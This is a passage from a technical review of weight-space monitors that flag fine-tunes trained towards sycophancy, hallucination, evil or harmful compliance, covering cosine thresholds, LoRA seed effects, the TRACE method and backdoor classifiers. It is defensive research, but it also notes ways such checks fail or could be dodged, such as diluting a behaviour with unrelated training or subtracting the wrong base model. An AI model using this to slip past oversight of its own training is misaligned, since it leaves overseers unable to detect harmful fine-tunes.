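| Llama, evil + hallucination | 0.00 | 3.17 | – | 1.52 |
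| Llama, evil + sycophancy | 0.00 | – | 13.98 | 76.88 |
| Llama, hallucination + sycophancy | – | 2.27 | 4.03 | 0.98 |
| Llama, all three | 0.00 | 5.55 | 5.50 | 1.52 |
| Qwen, evil + hallucination | 0.00 | 0.01 | – | 54.21 |
| Qwen, evil + sycophancy | 0.00 | – | 30.08 | 22.37 |
| Qwen, hallucination + sycophancy | – | 0.12 | 0.13 | 76.72 |
| Qwen, all three | 0.00 | 0.05 | 6.83 | 60.50 |

Subtracting any combination of vectors that includes the hallucination vector makes Llama lose nearly all its arithmetic ability. On Qwen, subtracting the evil vector alone cut the GSM8K score to 15.69, but subtracting the hallucination vector as well brought it back up to 54.21. Subtracting the evil and sycophancy vectors together left Qwen more sycophantic (a score of 30.08) than subtracting the sycophancy vector alone (5.79).

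The training-free edits combined better. Applying all three together on Llama brought every trait score below 2 and left GSM8K at 79.15, though coherence on the sycophancy questions fell to 61.14, below the floor. Plain task vectors did worse. With all three applied on Llama, hallucination was 44.71 and GSM8K was 32.90.

Perin and colleagues also measured how each single training-free edit affected the other two traits. Subtracting the hallucination edit from Qwen lowered prompted evil from 69.85 to 0.02, further than the evil edit did, and prompted sycophancy from 64.72 to 6.61. On Llama, the same edit lowered evil to 26.22 and sycophancy to 50.57, while the evil edit barely changed hallucination. A direction can therefore pass the steering test for the trait it is named after without being specific to that trait. Perhaps the hallucination edit weakens obedience to bad system prompts in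 general. Perin and colleagues published no such cross-checks for the contrastive vectors.

### Refusal

Kasliwal and colleagues added a contrastive refusal vector to Gemma-3-4B as a baseline for their own method, testing strengths from 0.5 to 2.5 in steps of 0.5. The vector worked well for hate speech. At a strength of 2.0, the model refused 96.8% of harmful requests and 4.2% of harmless ones. The useful range was much narrower for health advice. At 1.0, the model refused 47.2% of harmful requests and 4.2% of harmless ones, but at 1.5 the figures were 89.0% and 40.2%. A strength between 1.0 and 1.5 may work well, but they didn't test any.

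### From steering to monitoring

A team choosing a reference direction can use steering to rule out vectors that don't change the behaviour. If a vector passes this test, moving the weights along it is enough to change the behaviour. But a monitor relies on the assumption that every fine-tune with the behaviour moves the weights along that vector, and steering doesn't show that this is true.

A direction can change behaviour as intended and still be unreliable for monitoring. Let g be the gradient of a behaviour score with respect to the weights, so that a small weight change Δ raises the score by about g · Δ. If adding a small multiple of a vector v to the weights raises the score, then g · v is positive, but a monitor measures the cosine between v and Δ. In a model with three weights, let g = (1, 1, 0) and v = (1, 0, 0). A fine-tune with Δ = (0, 1, 0) raises the score as much as v does,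 but its cosine with v is 0, so the monitor misses it. A fine-tune with Δ = (1, −1, 0) doesn't change the score, but its cosine with v is 0.71, so the monitor raises a false alarm.

Both errors would disappear if v pointed in the same direction as g, because the cosine would then have the same sign as the change in the score. In Zhou and colleagues' analysis of a single training step, v and g do point in the same direction, as long as the score is the log-probability of the flattering answers minus that of the honest ones. Real runs depart from that analysis, so v and g will differ by an unknown amount.

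A model can acquire the same behaviour through perpendicular weight changes, as an experiment by Kasliwal and colleagues shows. Their method ranks the output channels of the model's feed-forward layers by how much they contribute to refusal, then trains only the top 15%. As a control, they trained only the bottom 15%. The two edits change different weights, so the cosine between them is exactly 0. Unedited Gemma-3-4B refused 8.0% of requests for sexual content. Training the top channels raised this to 74.2%, and training the bottom ones raised it to 70.6%, with 3.2% of harmless requests refused in both cases. On Llama-3.1-8B, training the bottom channels was less effective, giving a refusal rate of 46.2% against 63.8% for the top channels. The experiment forced each edit into its own set of weights. Without that restriction, two ordinary fine-tunes might well produce similar weight changes.

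Fine-tuning can also restore a behaviour without reversing the weight change that removed it. In *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026) edited the weights of five models to stop them refusing harmful requests, then fine-tuned them on ordinary instruction data that included a few refusals. Much of the refusal came back, but fine-tuning reversed less than 1% of the edit. A monitor that looked for movement back along the edit would have detected almost nothing. However, the edit came from an activation direction, and a contrastive vector built by training might be closer to the weight changes that later training makes.

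Work on activations also finds that a direction that can control a behaviour may not be what normally produces it. Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, found that steering towards a direction during training did not install emergent misalignment, even though injecting that direction causes it. Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu (2026), in *From Trait Vectors to Circuits*, studied sycophancy in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, one of the two models that Perin and colleagues used. Steering against a sycophancy direction lowered the average score from 80.2 to 38.7. They then instructed the model to flatter and replaced only its activation along that direction with the value it has under the opposite instructions. This produced less than a third of the change that the opposite instructions produce.

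For refusal in the same model, Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu disabled the connections that feed the refusal direction. Restoring the activation along that single direction recovered 94.2% of the lost refusal signal. A team would therefore have to measure separately for each behaviour how much of it depends on the direction that steers it.

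## How large must a cosine be to mean something?

No fixed threshold works, because a cosine of 0.07 can come from two runs of the same training or just from shared vocabulary. To interpret a cosine, a team has to compare it with those of harmless fine-tunes made in the same way.

### The chance level

Two random directions in a space with millions of dimensions are almost exactly perpendicular. To see how nearly, point one vector along an axis and give the other, random one a length of 1. The cosine is then the random vector's entry on that axis. The squares of its D entries add up to 1, so each square averages 1/D and a typical entry has a size of about 1/√D. For large D the entries follow a bell curve, and a bell curve's average absolute value is √(2/π), or about 0.8, times its standard deviation. So

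average |cos| ≈ √(2/(πD))

Watanabe, Kera and Kawamoto (2026), in *LoRA Superposition across Pretrained Models*, apply this to adapters that change 24 matrices of 768 by 768 weights, so D = 24 × 768², or about 14 million, and the chance level is 0.00021. With only three weights, a random pair of directions has a cosine above 0.89 or below −0.89, the value in the first worked example, about one time in nine.

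Watanabe and colleagues' adapters are for CLIP, a family of image models, and each one adapts a model to classify one set of images. Kawamoto and colleagues later added a comparison between tasks. A seed is the number that fixes the random choices in a training run.

| Two adapters | Average cosine |
|---|---|
| Random directions (absolute value) | 0.0002 |
| Same task, different pretrained models (absolute value) | 0.0013 |
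| Same pretrained model, different tasks | 0.014 |
| Same pretrained model and task, different seeds | 0.424 |

The 0.0013 figure shows why the base model matters when comparing weight changes. All seven CLIP models have the same architecture, so their weights can be subtracted and compared, but the result is nearly meaningless. This is because, as Kawamoto and colleagues explain, reordering the entries inside an attention head, consistently across its matrices, changes the weights without changing what the model does. Two models trained from scratch end up with different orders, so fine-tuning them on the same task changes different weights in each.

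If a monitor subtracts the wrong base model, the cosine with every reference will therefore be near zero, and the monitor will pass the fine-tune as harmless. This mistake is easy to make. Altaf (2026), in *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline*, compared the raw weights of a released fine-tune of the small open model OLMo 2 1B with those of the main released version of its supposed base, and found a cosine of 0.00. The difference between the two still had the statistical shape of an ordinary fine-tune. The true base was probably a separate mid-training checkpoint, whose raw weights had a cosine of 0.995 with the fine-tune's. Comparing raw weights is a good way to check the base model, although it is useless for comparing behaviour.

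### Low scores for similar training

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Pin Once, Swap Light*, trained separate LoRA adapters on GSM8K and SVAMP, two sets of arithmetic word problems. The cosine between the adapters was close to zero in every layer. The tasks are similar, so a low cosine is poor evidence that two fine-tunes taught different things.

Much of the reason is that LoRA's matrix A starts with random values, which limit the inputs the adapter can respond to. Suppose two fine-tunes receive the same gradient G for a weight matrix, but start from different random A matrices that hardly move during training. Each step changes B in proportion to GAᵀ, so the delta grows in proportion to GAᵀA. Multiplying by AᵀA keeps only roughly r random input directions out of d_in. The two adapters keep different directions, so their deltas have little in common despite the identical gradients. *Mostly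 Reading* derives an expected cosine of about r/d_in, which is about 0.002 for a rank of 8 and 4,096 inputs.

If the gradients instead have a cosine of c, then by the same argument the weight changes have a cosine of about c × r/d_in with different seeds and about c with a shared seed. Sharing a seed can therefore make the cosine between two fine-tunes hundreds of times larger.

In practice A does move, so the figures are higher than this, but the seed still has a large effect. Nikolich, Kiselev and colleagues (2026), in *Weight-Space Geometry of Offline Reasoning Training*, trained Qwen3-4B on maths solutions. Two runs with the same seed but different training objectives, one using all the solutions and the other only the correct ones, had a cosine of 0.996. Two runs with the same objective but different seeds had a cosine of only 0.07 at a low learning rate and 0.36 at a rate a hundred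 times higher. Models halfway between the two seeds performed about as well, so both seeds had led to effectively the same solution. In *Scaling Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning for Brain Encoding* (2026), adapters from different seeds had a cosine of 0.026, but the changes they made to the model's predictions had a correlation of 0.93.

A team should therefore give its reference fine-tunes and its test fine-tunes different seeds, or it will overestimate how well the check works on a stranger's adapter. It can also average several references. If separate runs of the same training have a cosine of ρ with one another, a new run has an expected cosine with the average of n references of about

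nρ / √(n + n(n − 1)ρ)

With ρ = 0.07, a single reference gives a cosine of 0.07, and the average of ten references gives 0.17. Averaging partly cancels the parts specific to each seed and keeps the parts the references share, but those include any shared formatting that a contrastive subtraction has not removed.

### Why beating chance is not enough

Nearly every pair of fine-tunes of the same model has a cosine higher than chance would produce. Among the document adapters in *Mostly Reading*, even the least similar of the 11,175 pairs has a cosine 192 standard deviations above what random adapters would give. The documents were Wikipedia articles on subjects from biology to law, so shared facts are unlikely to explain the similarity.

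The adapters do share a way of answering. An adapter trained on a different article recovered 82% of the improvement that the article's own adapter gave when the article was in the prompt, but only 2% when it was not. Each adapter had mostly learned to pull short answers out of a text, which any other fine-tune in the same format would presumably learn too.

Altaf's experiments are a better guide to full fine-tuning, which doesn't use LoRA's random A matrix. Altaf trained two small models on instructions, Wikipedia articles, Python code, and the same Wikipedia articles with each article's words shuffled. The figures are averages over the models' matrices.

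| Two fine-tunes | Qwen2.5-0.5B | SmolLM2-360M |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions, two seeds | 0.189 | 0.420 |
| Wikipedia, two seeds | 0.080 | 0.329 |
| Code, two seeds | 0.083 | 0.337 |
| Wikipedia and scrambled Wikipedia | 0.068 | 0.100 |
| Instructions and Wikipedia | 0.006 | 0.004 |
| Instructions and code | 0.003 | 0.004 |

On Qwen, the run on scrambled text scored almost as high as a second run on real Wikipedia articles, although a model can learn little from scrambled text except which words are common. A monitor that used Wikipedia as its reference would have trouble distinguishing the two. One reason for the high score is that the scrambled run used the same articles as the first real run, while the two real runs shared only 1% of their training rows.

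The right-hand column also shows that a threshold from one model is of little use on another. The training recipe matters as much. *From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models* (2026) trained adapters for the same base model on preferences between answers. Their average cosine with each other was 0.463 for knowledge questions and 0.245 for search tasks.

A low cosine can also fail to distinguish harmful training from harmless training. Nadaf compared the weight changes of three broadly misaligned models with a gradient that raises misalignment and found cosines of about 0.003, lower than the cosine for a single step of training on harmless chat.

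A well-matched control can separate the effect of the behaviour from other effects of training. Altaf trained Qwen with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which teaches a model to favour the better of two answers, and made a control by swapping the better and worse answers in a random half of the pairs. The control had the same text but no consistent preference to learn. The weight changes from two real runs had a cosine of 0.084, while those from the second real run and the control had a cosine of 0.001, although both comparisons involved the same share of common training pairs (16%). This is good evidence that the cosine can detect what a model learned to prefer, though Altaf trained only one control. However, the first real run shared all its pairs with the control and had a cosine of 0.040 with it, so shared data can produce a cosine about half as large as the one between the two real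 runs.

The sign of the comparison is essential. Altaf also measured the overlap between the main output directions of the deltas, a measure that is less sensitive to LoRA's seed. The overlap was 0.28 between the real runs and 0.27 between the first real run and the control. Reversing a delta leaves its output directions unchanged, so a monitor based on overlap could classify training against sycophancy as training towards it.

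### Scoring against harmless fine-tunes

The comparison set should contain fine-tunes that differ from a bad one only in the behaviour. Nghiem and colleagues built such a set for their activation monitor. They took questions about extreme sports with dangerous answers, had GPT-4o write a safe answer to each, and trained models on each version with the same settings. In two of the four models, the safe training moved the activations 65% and 72% as far as the dangerous training did, though the safely trained versions gave misaligned answers less than 0.5% of the time. For a weight monitor, a matched set would also use the same base model, LoRA rank and choice of matrices, with a range of seeds.

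Compute the cosine of each harmless fine-tune with the behaviour direction, and call the mean of these m and their standard deviation s. An unknown fine-tune with a cosine of c then gets the score

z = (c − m) / s

The cosines between pairs of document adapters have a mean of 0.0066 and a standard deviation of 0.0012. For random adapters of the same shapes, the mean is zero and the standard deviation is about 0.00002. If one of the document adapters were the reference, a new adapter with a cosine of 0.008 would be 400 standard deviations above the mean for random adapters, but its z measured against the other document pairs would be an unremarkable 1.2.

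The usual bell-curve table is unreliable for turning z into a probability. The highest cosine among those pairs is 0.013, about five standard deviations above the mean, and a bell curve would almost never produce that in 11,175 draws. It is safer to rank a new fine-tune's score against those of harmless fine-tunes. If the new one is also harmless and made in the same way as n others, the probability that it scores higher than all of them is 1/(n + 1). Nineteen harmless fine-tunes are therefore enough for a false positive rate of 5%, and 99 for 1%. When bad fine-tunes are rare, most alarms may be false even at 1%, so a serious monitor could need hundreds of harmless fine-tunes.

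An easy comparison set makes a check look much better than it is. Kawamoto and colleagues tested whether a cosine could detect a particular CLIP adapter in a sum of several adapters. The AUROC was 1.00 when the comparison mixture just lacked that adapter, but fell to 0.78 when an independent adapter for the same model and task took its place. In the harder test, a threshold meant to give 5% false positives caught only 52% of the true cases. A behaviour monitor doesn't need to identify a particular adapter, so flagging the replacement might well count as a correct detection. But a sycophancy monitor tested only against fine-tunes on Python code would also look better than it is.

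### Cosine or projection?

The size of a change, which the cosine ignores, matters because a small enough step in a bad direction has almost no effect. The alternative is the projection of the delta onto the behaviour direction v, which is how far the weights moved that way:

projection = (ΔW · v) / |v| = |ΔW| cos(ΔW, v)

In one of Nikolich and colleagues' reinforcement-learning runs, the delta had a length of 0.30, compared with 2.84 for ordinary fine-tuning. If both deltas had a cosine of 0.05 with a sycophancy direction, their projections onto it would be 0.015 and 0.14.

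Projection is also less sensitive than cosine to dilution by unrelated training. When a fine-tune learns many things besides the behaviour, its delta gets longer, which lowers the cosine but not necessarily the projection. In the cooking-tips example, the suspicious fine-tune had a cosine of 0.24 with the contrastive vector, but its projection was 1.0, compared with 0.05 for the harmless one. A developer could therefore hide a behaviour from a cosine check by adding a lot of unrelated training, but this would lower the projection less.

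However, long training runs have large projections on almost every direction. Altaf found that the weight changes in official chat versions of seven open models were 1% to 13% as long as the original weights, while those in three maths and coding specialists were 89% to 156% as long. A specialist with a tiny cosine could easily have a larger projection than a thoroughly sycophantic fine-tune with a small weight change. In Kawamoto and colleagues' harder test, the projection caught 30% of the true cases, compared with 52% for the cosine.

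It makes sense to compute both cosine and relative size, and to compare each with its value in harmless fine-tunes of similar length. *Block-Level Weight-Space Structure Persists Under Post-Training* (2026) also uses the two together when comparing whole blocks of weights.

A delta's length also shows whether there is a real change to compare. Developers often store weights in a format that keeps only eight significant binary digits, and rounding can erase small changes. Altaf found that in the last two training stages of OLMo 2 1B, 39% and 52% of the entries in the deltas were exactly zero, and much of the rest may have been rounding error. A cosine computed from such a delta partly measures similarity to noise.

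### What one number averages away

A cosine over the whole model is a weighted sum of the cosines of its matrices. If aₗ and bₗ are the parts of two deltas in matrix l, then

cos(a, b) = Σₗ wₗ cos(aₗ, bₗ), where wₗ = |aₗ||bₗ| / (|a||b|)

The result depends mostly on the matrices in which both deltas have large norms. *Mostly Reading* and Altaf instead weight every matrix equally, so their figures are not strictly comparable with the CLIP figures.

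Either kind of average can hide a pattern. *The Weight of Silence* (2026), a study of a language model that plays chess, compares the deltas from two training recipes in each of 40 layers. The cosine averages 0.052 over the first 27 layers and −0.011 over the last 13, so the overall average of about 0.03 describes neither group. Nikolich and colleagues compared ordinary fine-tuning with a variant that gives less weight to words the model is unsure of, and found an even larger spread across layers. The overall cosine was 0.57, but it was close to 1 in some layers and well below 0.5 in others.

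Testing each matrix separately can reveal a behaviour that changes only a few of them, but it also makes false positives more likely. With 224 matrices and a false positive rate of 1% for each, a harmless fine-tune would produce about two false positives on average. One remedy is to find the highest z across all the matrices for each harmless fine-tune, and to flag an unknown fine-tune only if its highest z exceeds most of those.

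### Computing the cosine from LoRA files

Comparing the stored A and B matrices directly is misleading because (BR)(R⁻¹A) = BA for any invertible matrix R, so different matrices can give the same delta. A rank-2 delta is the sum b₁a₁ᵀ + b₂a₂ᵀ, where b₁ and b₂ are the columns of B, and a₁ᵀ and a₂ᵀ are the rows of A. Storing the second term first doesn't change the delta, but if b₁ and b₂ are perpendicular, the cosine between the old B and the new one is 0.

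Comparing only the A matrices can produce the opposite error, because A mostly reflects its random starting values. In *Rethinking Parameter Sharing for LLM Fine-Tuning with Multiple LoRAs*, Ban and Ji (2025) fine-tuned LLaMA2-7B on classification and on summarisation. The A matrices for the two tasks ended up very similar when the runs used the same seed, whereas runs with different seeds produced A matrices with little in common, even on the same task. R does not affect the similarity measure they used, so this is a separate problem.

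The cosine of the full deltas avoids both problems, and it is cheap to compute. The inner product of two matrices M and N is tr(MᵀN), where the trace, tr, is the sum of the diagonal entries. For two LoRA deltas,

⟨B₁A₁, B₂A₂⟩ = tr(A₁ᵀB₁ᵀB₂A₂) = tr((B₁ᵀB₂)(A₂A₁ᵀ))

The last step moves A₁ᵀ from the front to the back, which never changes a trace. Both brackets are now small matrices, 8 by 8 if both adapters have rank 8, though the ranks can differ. Replacing B₁ and A₁ with B₁R and R⁻¹A₁ adds an Rᵀ at the front and its inverse at the back, and these cancel when the inverse is moved to the front.

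For a rank-1 example, let B₁ be a column with entries 1 and 2, A₁ the row (3, 1), B₂ a column with entries 2 and 1, and A₂ the row (1, −1). The first full delta, B₁A₁, has rows (3, 1) and (6, 2), and the second, B₂A₂, has rows (2, −2) and (1, −1). Multiplying them entry by entry and adding the products gives 6 − 2 + 6 − 2 = 8. The shorter method multiplies the dot product of the B columns by the dot product of the A rows, which gives (1 × 2 + 2 × 1) × (3 × 1 − 1 × 1) = 4 × 2 = 8.

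For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and a rank of 8, the short way takes about half a million multiplications instead of 285 million. Multiplying each result by both adapters' scaling factors (α/r) and summing over all the matrices gives the inner product of the whole deltas. Using the same adapter twice in this calculation gives its squared length.

A contrastive vector needs nothing more, because

ΔW · (Δ₊ − Δ₋) = ΔW · Δ₊ − ΔW · Δ₋

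|Δ₊ − Δ₋|² = |Δ₊|² + |Δ₋|² − 2 Δ₊ · Δ₋

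## Can weight changes show that a model was trained to comply with harmful requests?

In controlled tests, weight changes can show that a model was trained to comply with harmful requests if harmful examples make up about 5% or more of the training data. The best evidence comes from Bao and colleagues' method, TRACE. It measures whether a weight change is closer to those of known harmful fine-tunes or known harmless ones, rather than taking its cosine with one behaviour direction.

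TRACE is built to detect training for harmful compliance (answering harmful requests that the original model would refuse), not emergent misalignment. The requests in insecure-code training data are all ordinary programming requests, and TRACE's harmless references include programming tasks, so a model fine-tuned on that data might well look harmless. Bao and colleagues did not test such a model.

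### The reference banks and the score

For each base model, Bao and colleagues made three reference banks of up to 16 fine-tunes each:

- Harmful compliance: harmful requests with answers that comply, from two public datasets, PKU-SafeRLHF and BeaverTails.
- Refusal: harmful requests from the same datasets, each answered with one of eight fixed refusals.
- Benign: ordinary conversations, GSM8K maths problems and short programming tasks.

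A reference fine-tune needs little data or compute. It trains a rank-8 LoRA on the query and value matrices for 100 steps, which is 25 passes through 64 examples. The four main base models were the chat models Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B, Qwen3-8B and OLMo-3-7B.

The average weight delta in a bank is its prototype. Call the three prototypes μ_C for compliance, μ_S for refusal and μ_B for benign training. TRACE combines the two harmless ones into μ_N = ½(μ_S + μ_B). It then looks for the mixture of μ_C and μ_N that comes closest to the unknown delta x, using only coefficients that are zero or positive:

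minimise |x − γ_C μ_C − γ_N μ_N|², with γ_C, γ_N ≥ 0

s_H = γ_C / (γ_C + γ_N)

A tiny constant in the denominator prevents division by zero. The method is nonnegative least squares, which with two prototypes requires only the inner products among x, μ_C and μ_N.

Suppose a model has two weights, with μ_C = (2, 0) and μ_N = (0, 1), and an unknown fine-tune has the delta (1, 1.5). This delta equals 0.5μ_C + 1.5μ_N, so s_H = 0.5/(0.5 + 1.5) = 0.25. Doubling the delta doubles both coefficients, so the score stays the same.

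The score of 0.25 doesn't mean that a quarter of the training data was harmful. If training had changed the harmful references less, so that μ_C was (1, 0), the same delta would score 1/2.5 = 0.4.

Unrelated training lowers a cosine but not the score. If there is a third weight that neither prototype changes, and the unknown delta is (1, 1.5, 10), the delta's cosine with μ_C falls from 0.55 to 0.10, but s_H is still 0.25. However, the score can depend on a very small part of the delta. A delta of (0.001, 0, 10) barely overlaps with either prototype, but it scores 1 because all of that overlap is with μ_C. A team using TRACE should therefore also check how much of the delta the fit leaves unexplained.

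Real prototypes overlap, because all fine-tunes share some changes. Write them as μ_C = s + b and μ_N = s − b, where s is the shared part and b the behaviour part. For a delta of ps + qb, with q between −p and p, the fit gives

s_H = ½(1 + q/p)

So the score compares the amount of behaviour with the amount of shared change. If we leave out the noise in the earlier cooking-tips example, the references are (4, 1) and (4, −1). The harmless fine-tune, (4, 0), scores 0.5, and the suspicious one, (4, 1), scores 1. Their cosines with the contrastive vector were only 0.01 and 0.24.

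Bao and colleagues tested alternatives to this design. Fitting the three prototypes separately lowered the rank correlation with the share of harmful data from 0.988 to 0.901. Using γ_C alone instead of the ratio lowered the AUROC for telling compliance from refusal from 0.990 to 0.892, presumably because γ_C also grows with the size of the delta.

### From no harmful data to all harmful data

The main experiment mixed harmful-compliance and benign examples in 19 proportions, from 0% to 100% harmful. Ten runs per proportion on each of the four models gave 760 fine-tunes, each trained on 100 examples for 100 steps.

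The rank correlation between the harmful share and s_H was 0.988 for Llama, 0.986 for Mistral, 0.987 for Qwen and 0.992 for OLMo. A rank correlation is 1 when fine-tunes with a larger harmful share always score higher. A straight line explained 95% to 99% of the variation in the scores. The deltas themselves don't lie on a straight line. On Llama, mixing the purely harmful and purely harmless deltas in the right proportion gave a poor approximation of the delta from mixed training, although the score still rose almost linearly.

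Independent work with another method supports the idea that weights record the mix of training data. *WARP* (Huang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned two small, older models, BERT and GPT-2, on mixtures of text classes such as news topics. It estimated each class's share by measuring how strongly examples of that class would push the model in the direction it had moved. The best version of the method was off by about 5 percentage points per class on BERT and 10 on GPT-2, compared with 15 for guessing equal shares. The method is less convenient than TRACE because it needs labelled examples of every class and has to run them through the model.

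Bao and colleagues concluded that s_H depends on the share of harmful examples rather than their number. They varied the dataset size from 50 to 200 examples, and at the same share the score changed by less than 0.02 on average. The share alone explained 92% to 97% of the variation in scores, compared with 61% to 76% for the number alone. But every run processed 16 examples in each of 100 steps, so a run with a 10% share trained on harmful answers about 160 times, whether its dataset contained 5 different ones or 20. The experiment rules out the number of distinct examples as the main cause, but it can't separate the share from the total amount of harmful training.

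Longer training alone does not produce a high score. In another set of runs, Bao and colleagues saved checkpoints from step 10 to step 200. The weight changes grew under all three training goals, but the score, s_H, stayed flat or fell in six of the eight combinations of a model and a harmless goal. It rose modestly in the other two, Mistral trained on refusals and Qwen trained on benign data.

### The same prompts with different answers

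Training data with more harmful compliance also contains more harmful prompts, so s_H might only measure exposure to text about weapons and crime. To test this, Bao and colleagues trained pairs of fine-tunes with the same harmful prompts, the same benign examples in the same order, and the same random seed. The training answers complied with the harmful prompts in one fine-tune of each pair and refused them in the other. As the share of harmful prompts increased, scores rose in the fine-tunes trained on compliance, but stayed much lower and generally fell in those trained on refusals. Across all shares, s_H separated the two kinds with an AUROC of 0.988.

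This is strong evidence against exposure as the explanation, but the pairs differ in more than compliance. The refusals come from eight fixed templates, while the harmful answers are all different. The refusal bank uses the same templates, so TRACE may partly be detecting those sentences. When 75% or more of the prompts were harmful, the length of the delta alone separated compliance from refusal perfectly, perhaps because learning eight stock sentences changes the weights less than learning a hundred varied answers.

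The length of the delta can't explain the result at low shares, though. When 5% of the prompts were harmful, it had an AUROC of 0.625, while TRACE had 0.998. Refusal templates can't explain why TRACE also had an AUROC of 0.995 at that share against purely benign fine-tunes, which contain no refusals. Text length doesn't explain the result either, because s_H and the harmful share still had a correlation of 0.95 to 0.98 after controlling for the length of prompts and answers. A better control for templates would use refusals that the model writes itself, so that each one is different.

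### Detection compared with other checks

Bao and colleagues compared TRACE with five other checks in four settings. "Familiar data" means the tested fine-tunes used the same datasets as the references. "Other dataset" means the references used PKU-SafeRLHF and the tested fine-tunes used BeaverTails, or the reverse. "New data" means a fresh collection of 98 harmful examples, 100 programming tasks and 97 maths problems, with no prompts from the earlier data. The table shows AUROCs averaged over the four models.

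| Check | Familiar data | Matched pairs | Other dataset | New data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRACE | 0.911 | 0.988 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Length of the delta | 0.709 | 0.744 | 0.643 | 0.704 |
| Singular-value statistics | 0.640 | 0.681 | 0.632 | 0.664 |
| Singular directions | 0.586 | 0.566 | 0.613 | 0.661 |
| Activation differences | 0.676 | 0.661 | 0.734 | 0.727 |
| Trained classifier | 0.435 | 0.152 | 0.333 | 0.353 |

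It seems odd that TRACE does worst on familiar data. The likely reason is that the tests on unfamiliar data were easier. They started at a harmful share of 5%, whereas the sweep on familiar data started at 1%, which is where TRACE struggles:

| AUROC by harmful share | 1% | 2% | 5% | 10% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRACE, compliance against benign | 0.718 | 0.843 | 0.995 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
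| Length of the delta, compliance against benign | 0.500 | 0.513 | 0.605 | 0.665 | 0.963 |
| Activation differences, compliance against benign | 0.548 | 0.573 | 0.650 | 0.768 | 0.735 |
| TRACE, compliance against refusal | 0.843 | 0.955 | 0.998 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Trained classifier, compliance against refusal | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.230 | 0.144 | 0.300 |

TRACE's AUROC against benign fine-tunes averages 0.94 over all eight shares that Bao and colleagues tested, close to the 0.911 in the first table. The tests on unfamiliar data also compared compliance with refusal, which is the easier comparison at low shares. The results show that TRACE works on prompts its references never contained, but not that unfamiliar data makes detection easier.

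The two public datasets are also closely related and share a first author, so swapping them is a mild test. Even so, the rank correlation between harmful share and score fell to 0.79 for Llama when the datasets were swapped one way. It was at least 0.938 in the other seven cases, and 0.98 to 0.99 on the new data.

Even with high AUROCs, a team would have to set its own threshold for each base model, using harmless fine-tunes made with various settings. On Qwen3-14B, the average score rose from 0.10 when none of the training data was harmful to 0.85 when all of it was, and on Qwen3-32B it rose from 0.15 to 0.92. When Bao and colleagues changed the learning rate, the number of steps, the LoRA rank and α one at a time, the order of the scores barely changed, but their scale shifted.

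### Why some checks score below chance

The trained classifier often ranked the two groups the wrong way round, with AUROCs well below 0.5. Sun, Cong and colleagues (2024) designed it in *PEFTGuard* to recognise adapters with backdoors, and it learns from adapters labelled as clean or backdoored. It was almost perfect in their own tests. But when they trained a classifier on ordinary LoRA adapters and tested it on AdaLoRA adapters, whose rank is adjusted during training, its AUROC fell from 1.000 to 0.000, meaning that every clean adapter got a higher backdoor score than every backdoored one. A classifier can evidently learn a feature that is associated with backdoors in one setting but with clean adapters in another.

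Bao and colleagues retrained the classifier on their own harmful and harmless fine-tunes, but they first pooled each matrix into a smaller summary to save memory. This pooling may have weakened the classifier, since its accuracy fell from 98% to 50% when Sun and colleagues replaced its first layer with average pooling.

Neither explanation fully accounts for the 0.000 at harmful shares of 1% and 2%. At 1%, the training data for the two fine-tunes in a matched pair differ in the answers to one example in a hundred. Yet on all four models the classifier gave every refusal-trained fine-tune a higher score than every compliance-trained one. Reversing the sign of its scores would raise its result to 1.000, compared with TRACE's 0.843. The classifier may have detected some unintended difference between the two sets of fine-tunes, a possibility Bao and colleagues do not discuss. Until the cause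 is known, its results are weak evidence about the ability of trained classifiers to detect harmful compliance.

Other baselines also performed below their potential. *Watch the Weights* (Zhong and Raghunathan, 2026) uses singular directions of the weight change to monitor activations as the model runs. The version in the table only compares the directions and ignores their sign, so it can't easily distinguish a push towards compliance from a push away from it. The check based on activation differences comes from *CANARY* (Parekh, 2026), which reports an AUROC of 1.000 on a model with half a billion parameters when 1% of the training data was harmful. Bao and colleagues found no official code, so they rebuilt the method from its description. They used one fixed set of 30 prompts, while Parekh chose prompts from the same field as the harmful data. TRACE's results are strong, but the table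 probably exaggerates its lead over the alternatives.

### How many references are needed?

One reference per bank was enough to put fine-tunes in roughly the right order, with a rank correlation of 0.92 to 0.96, but individual scores were unstable. When Bao and colleagues drew different references on Llama, a fine-tune's score had a standard deviation of 0.09 with one reference per bank and 0.03 with eight.

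A bank counted as large enough if its scores had a correlation of at least 0.95 with the full bank's scores, differed from them by no more than 0.05 on average, and separated fine-tunes with 10% harmful data from benign ones with an AUROC of at least 0.97. Four references per bank were enough on Llama and Mistral, and eight were enough on Qwen and OLMo. Each base model therefore needs 12 or 24 short LoRA runs, after which checking a new fine-tune requires only inner products.

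The check doesn't need every layer. A quarter of the layers, spaced evenly through the model, gave rank correlations of 0.968 to 0.987, compared with 0.988 to 0.992 for all layers. If a team can check only a quarter of the layers, middle layers work better than early ones.

### Does a high score mean a dangerous model?

A model trained on harmful answers usually becomes easier to misuse, but s_H is computed without testing the model's behaviour. To check whether s_H is related to ease of misuse, Bao and colleagues attacked 300 checkpoints with four automated jailbreak methods, which search for wordings that get a model to answer harmful requests. They measured the attack success rate, which is the share of responses that a separate classifier judged harmful.

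| Model | Rank correlation of s_H with attack success | Correlation within the same goal and training stage |
|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.931 | 0.52 |
| Mistral | 0.716 | −0.18 |
| Qwen | 0.887 | 0.31 |
| OLMo | 0.854 | 0.30 |

The correlations in the middle column are high partly because the checkpoints come from three very different kinds of training. Those trained to comply have high scores and are vulnerable to attacks, while those trained to refuse have low scores and are resistant. The right-hand column removes this effect by controlling for the goal and length of training. The remaining correlations are modest, and Mistral's has the wrong sign. So s_H is good evidence of which kind of training a model had, but weaker evidence of which of two similarly trained models is more dangerous.

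In a larger test that was closer to real fine-tuning, Bao and colleagues trained Llama and Qwen on sets of 10,000 examples from Tülu 3, a public collection for instruction training, and replaced up to 10% of each set with harmful-compliance examples. They reused the references from the 64-example runs. The rank correlation between the share of harmful examples and the score was 0.979 for Llama and 0.992 for Qwen.

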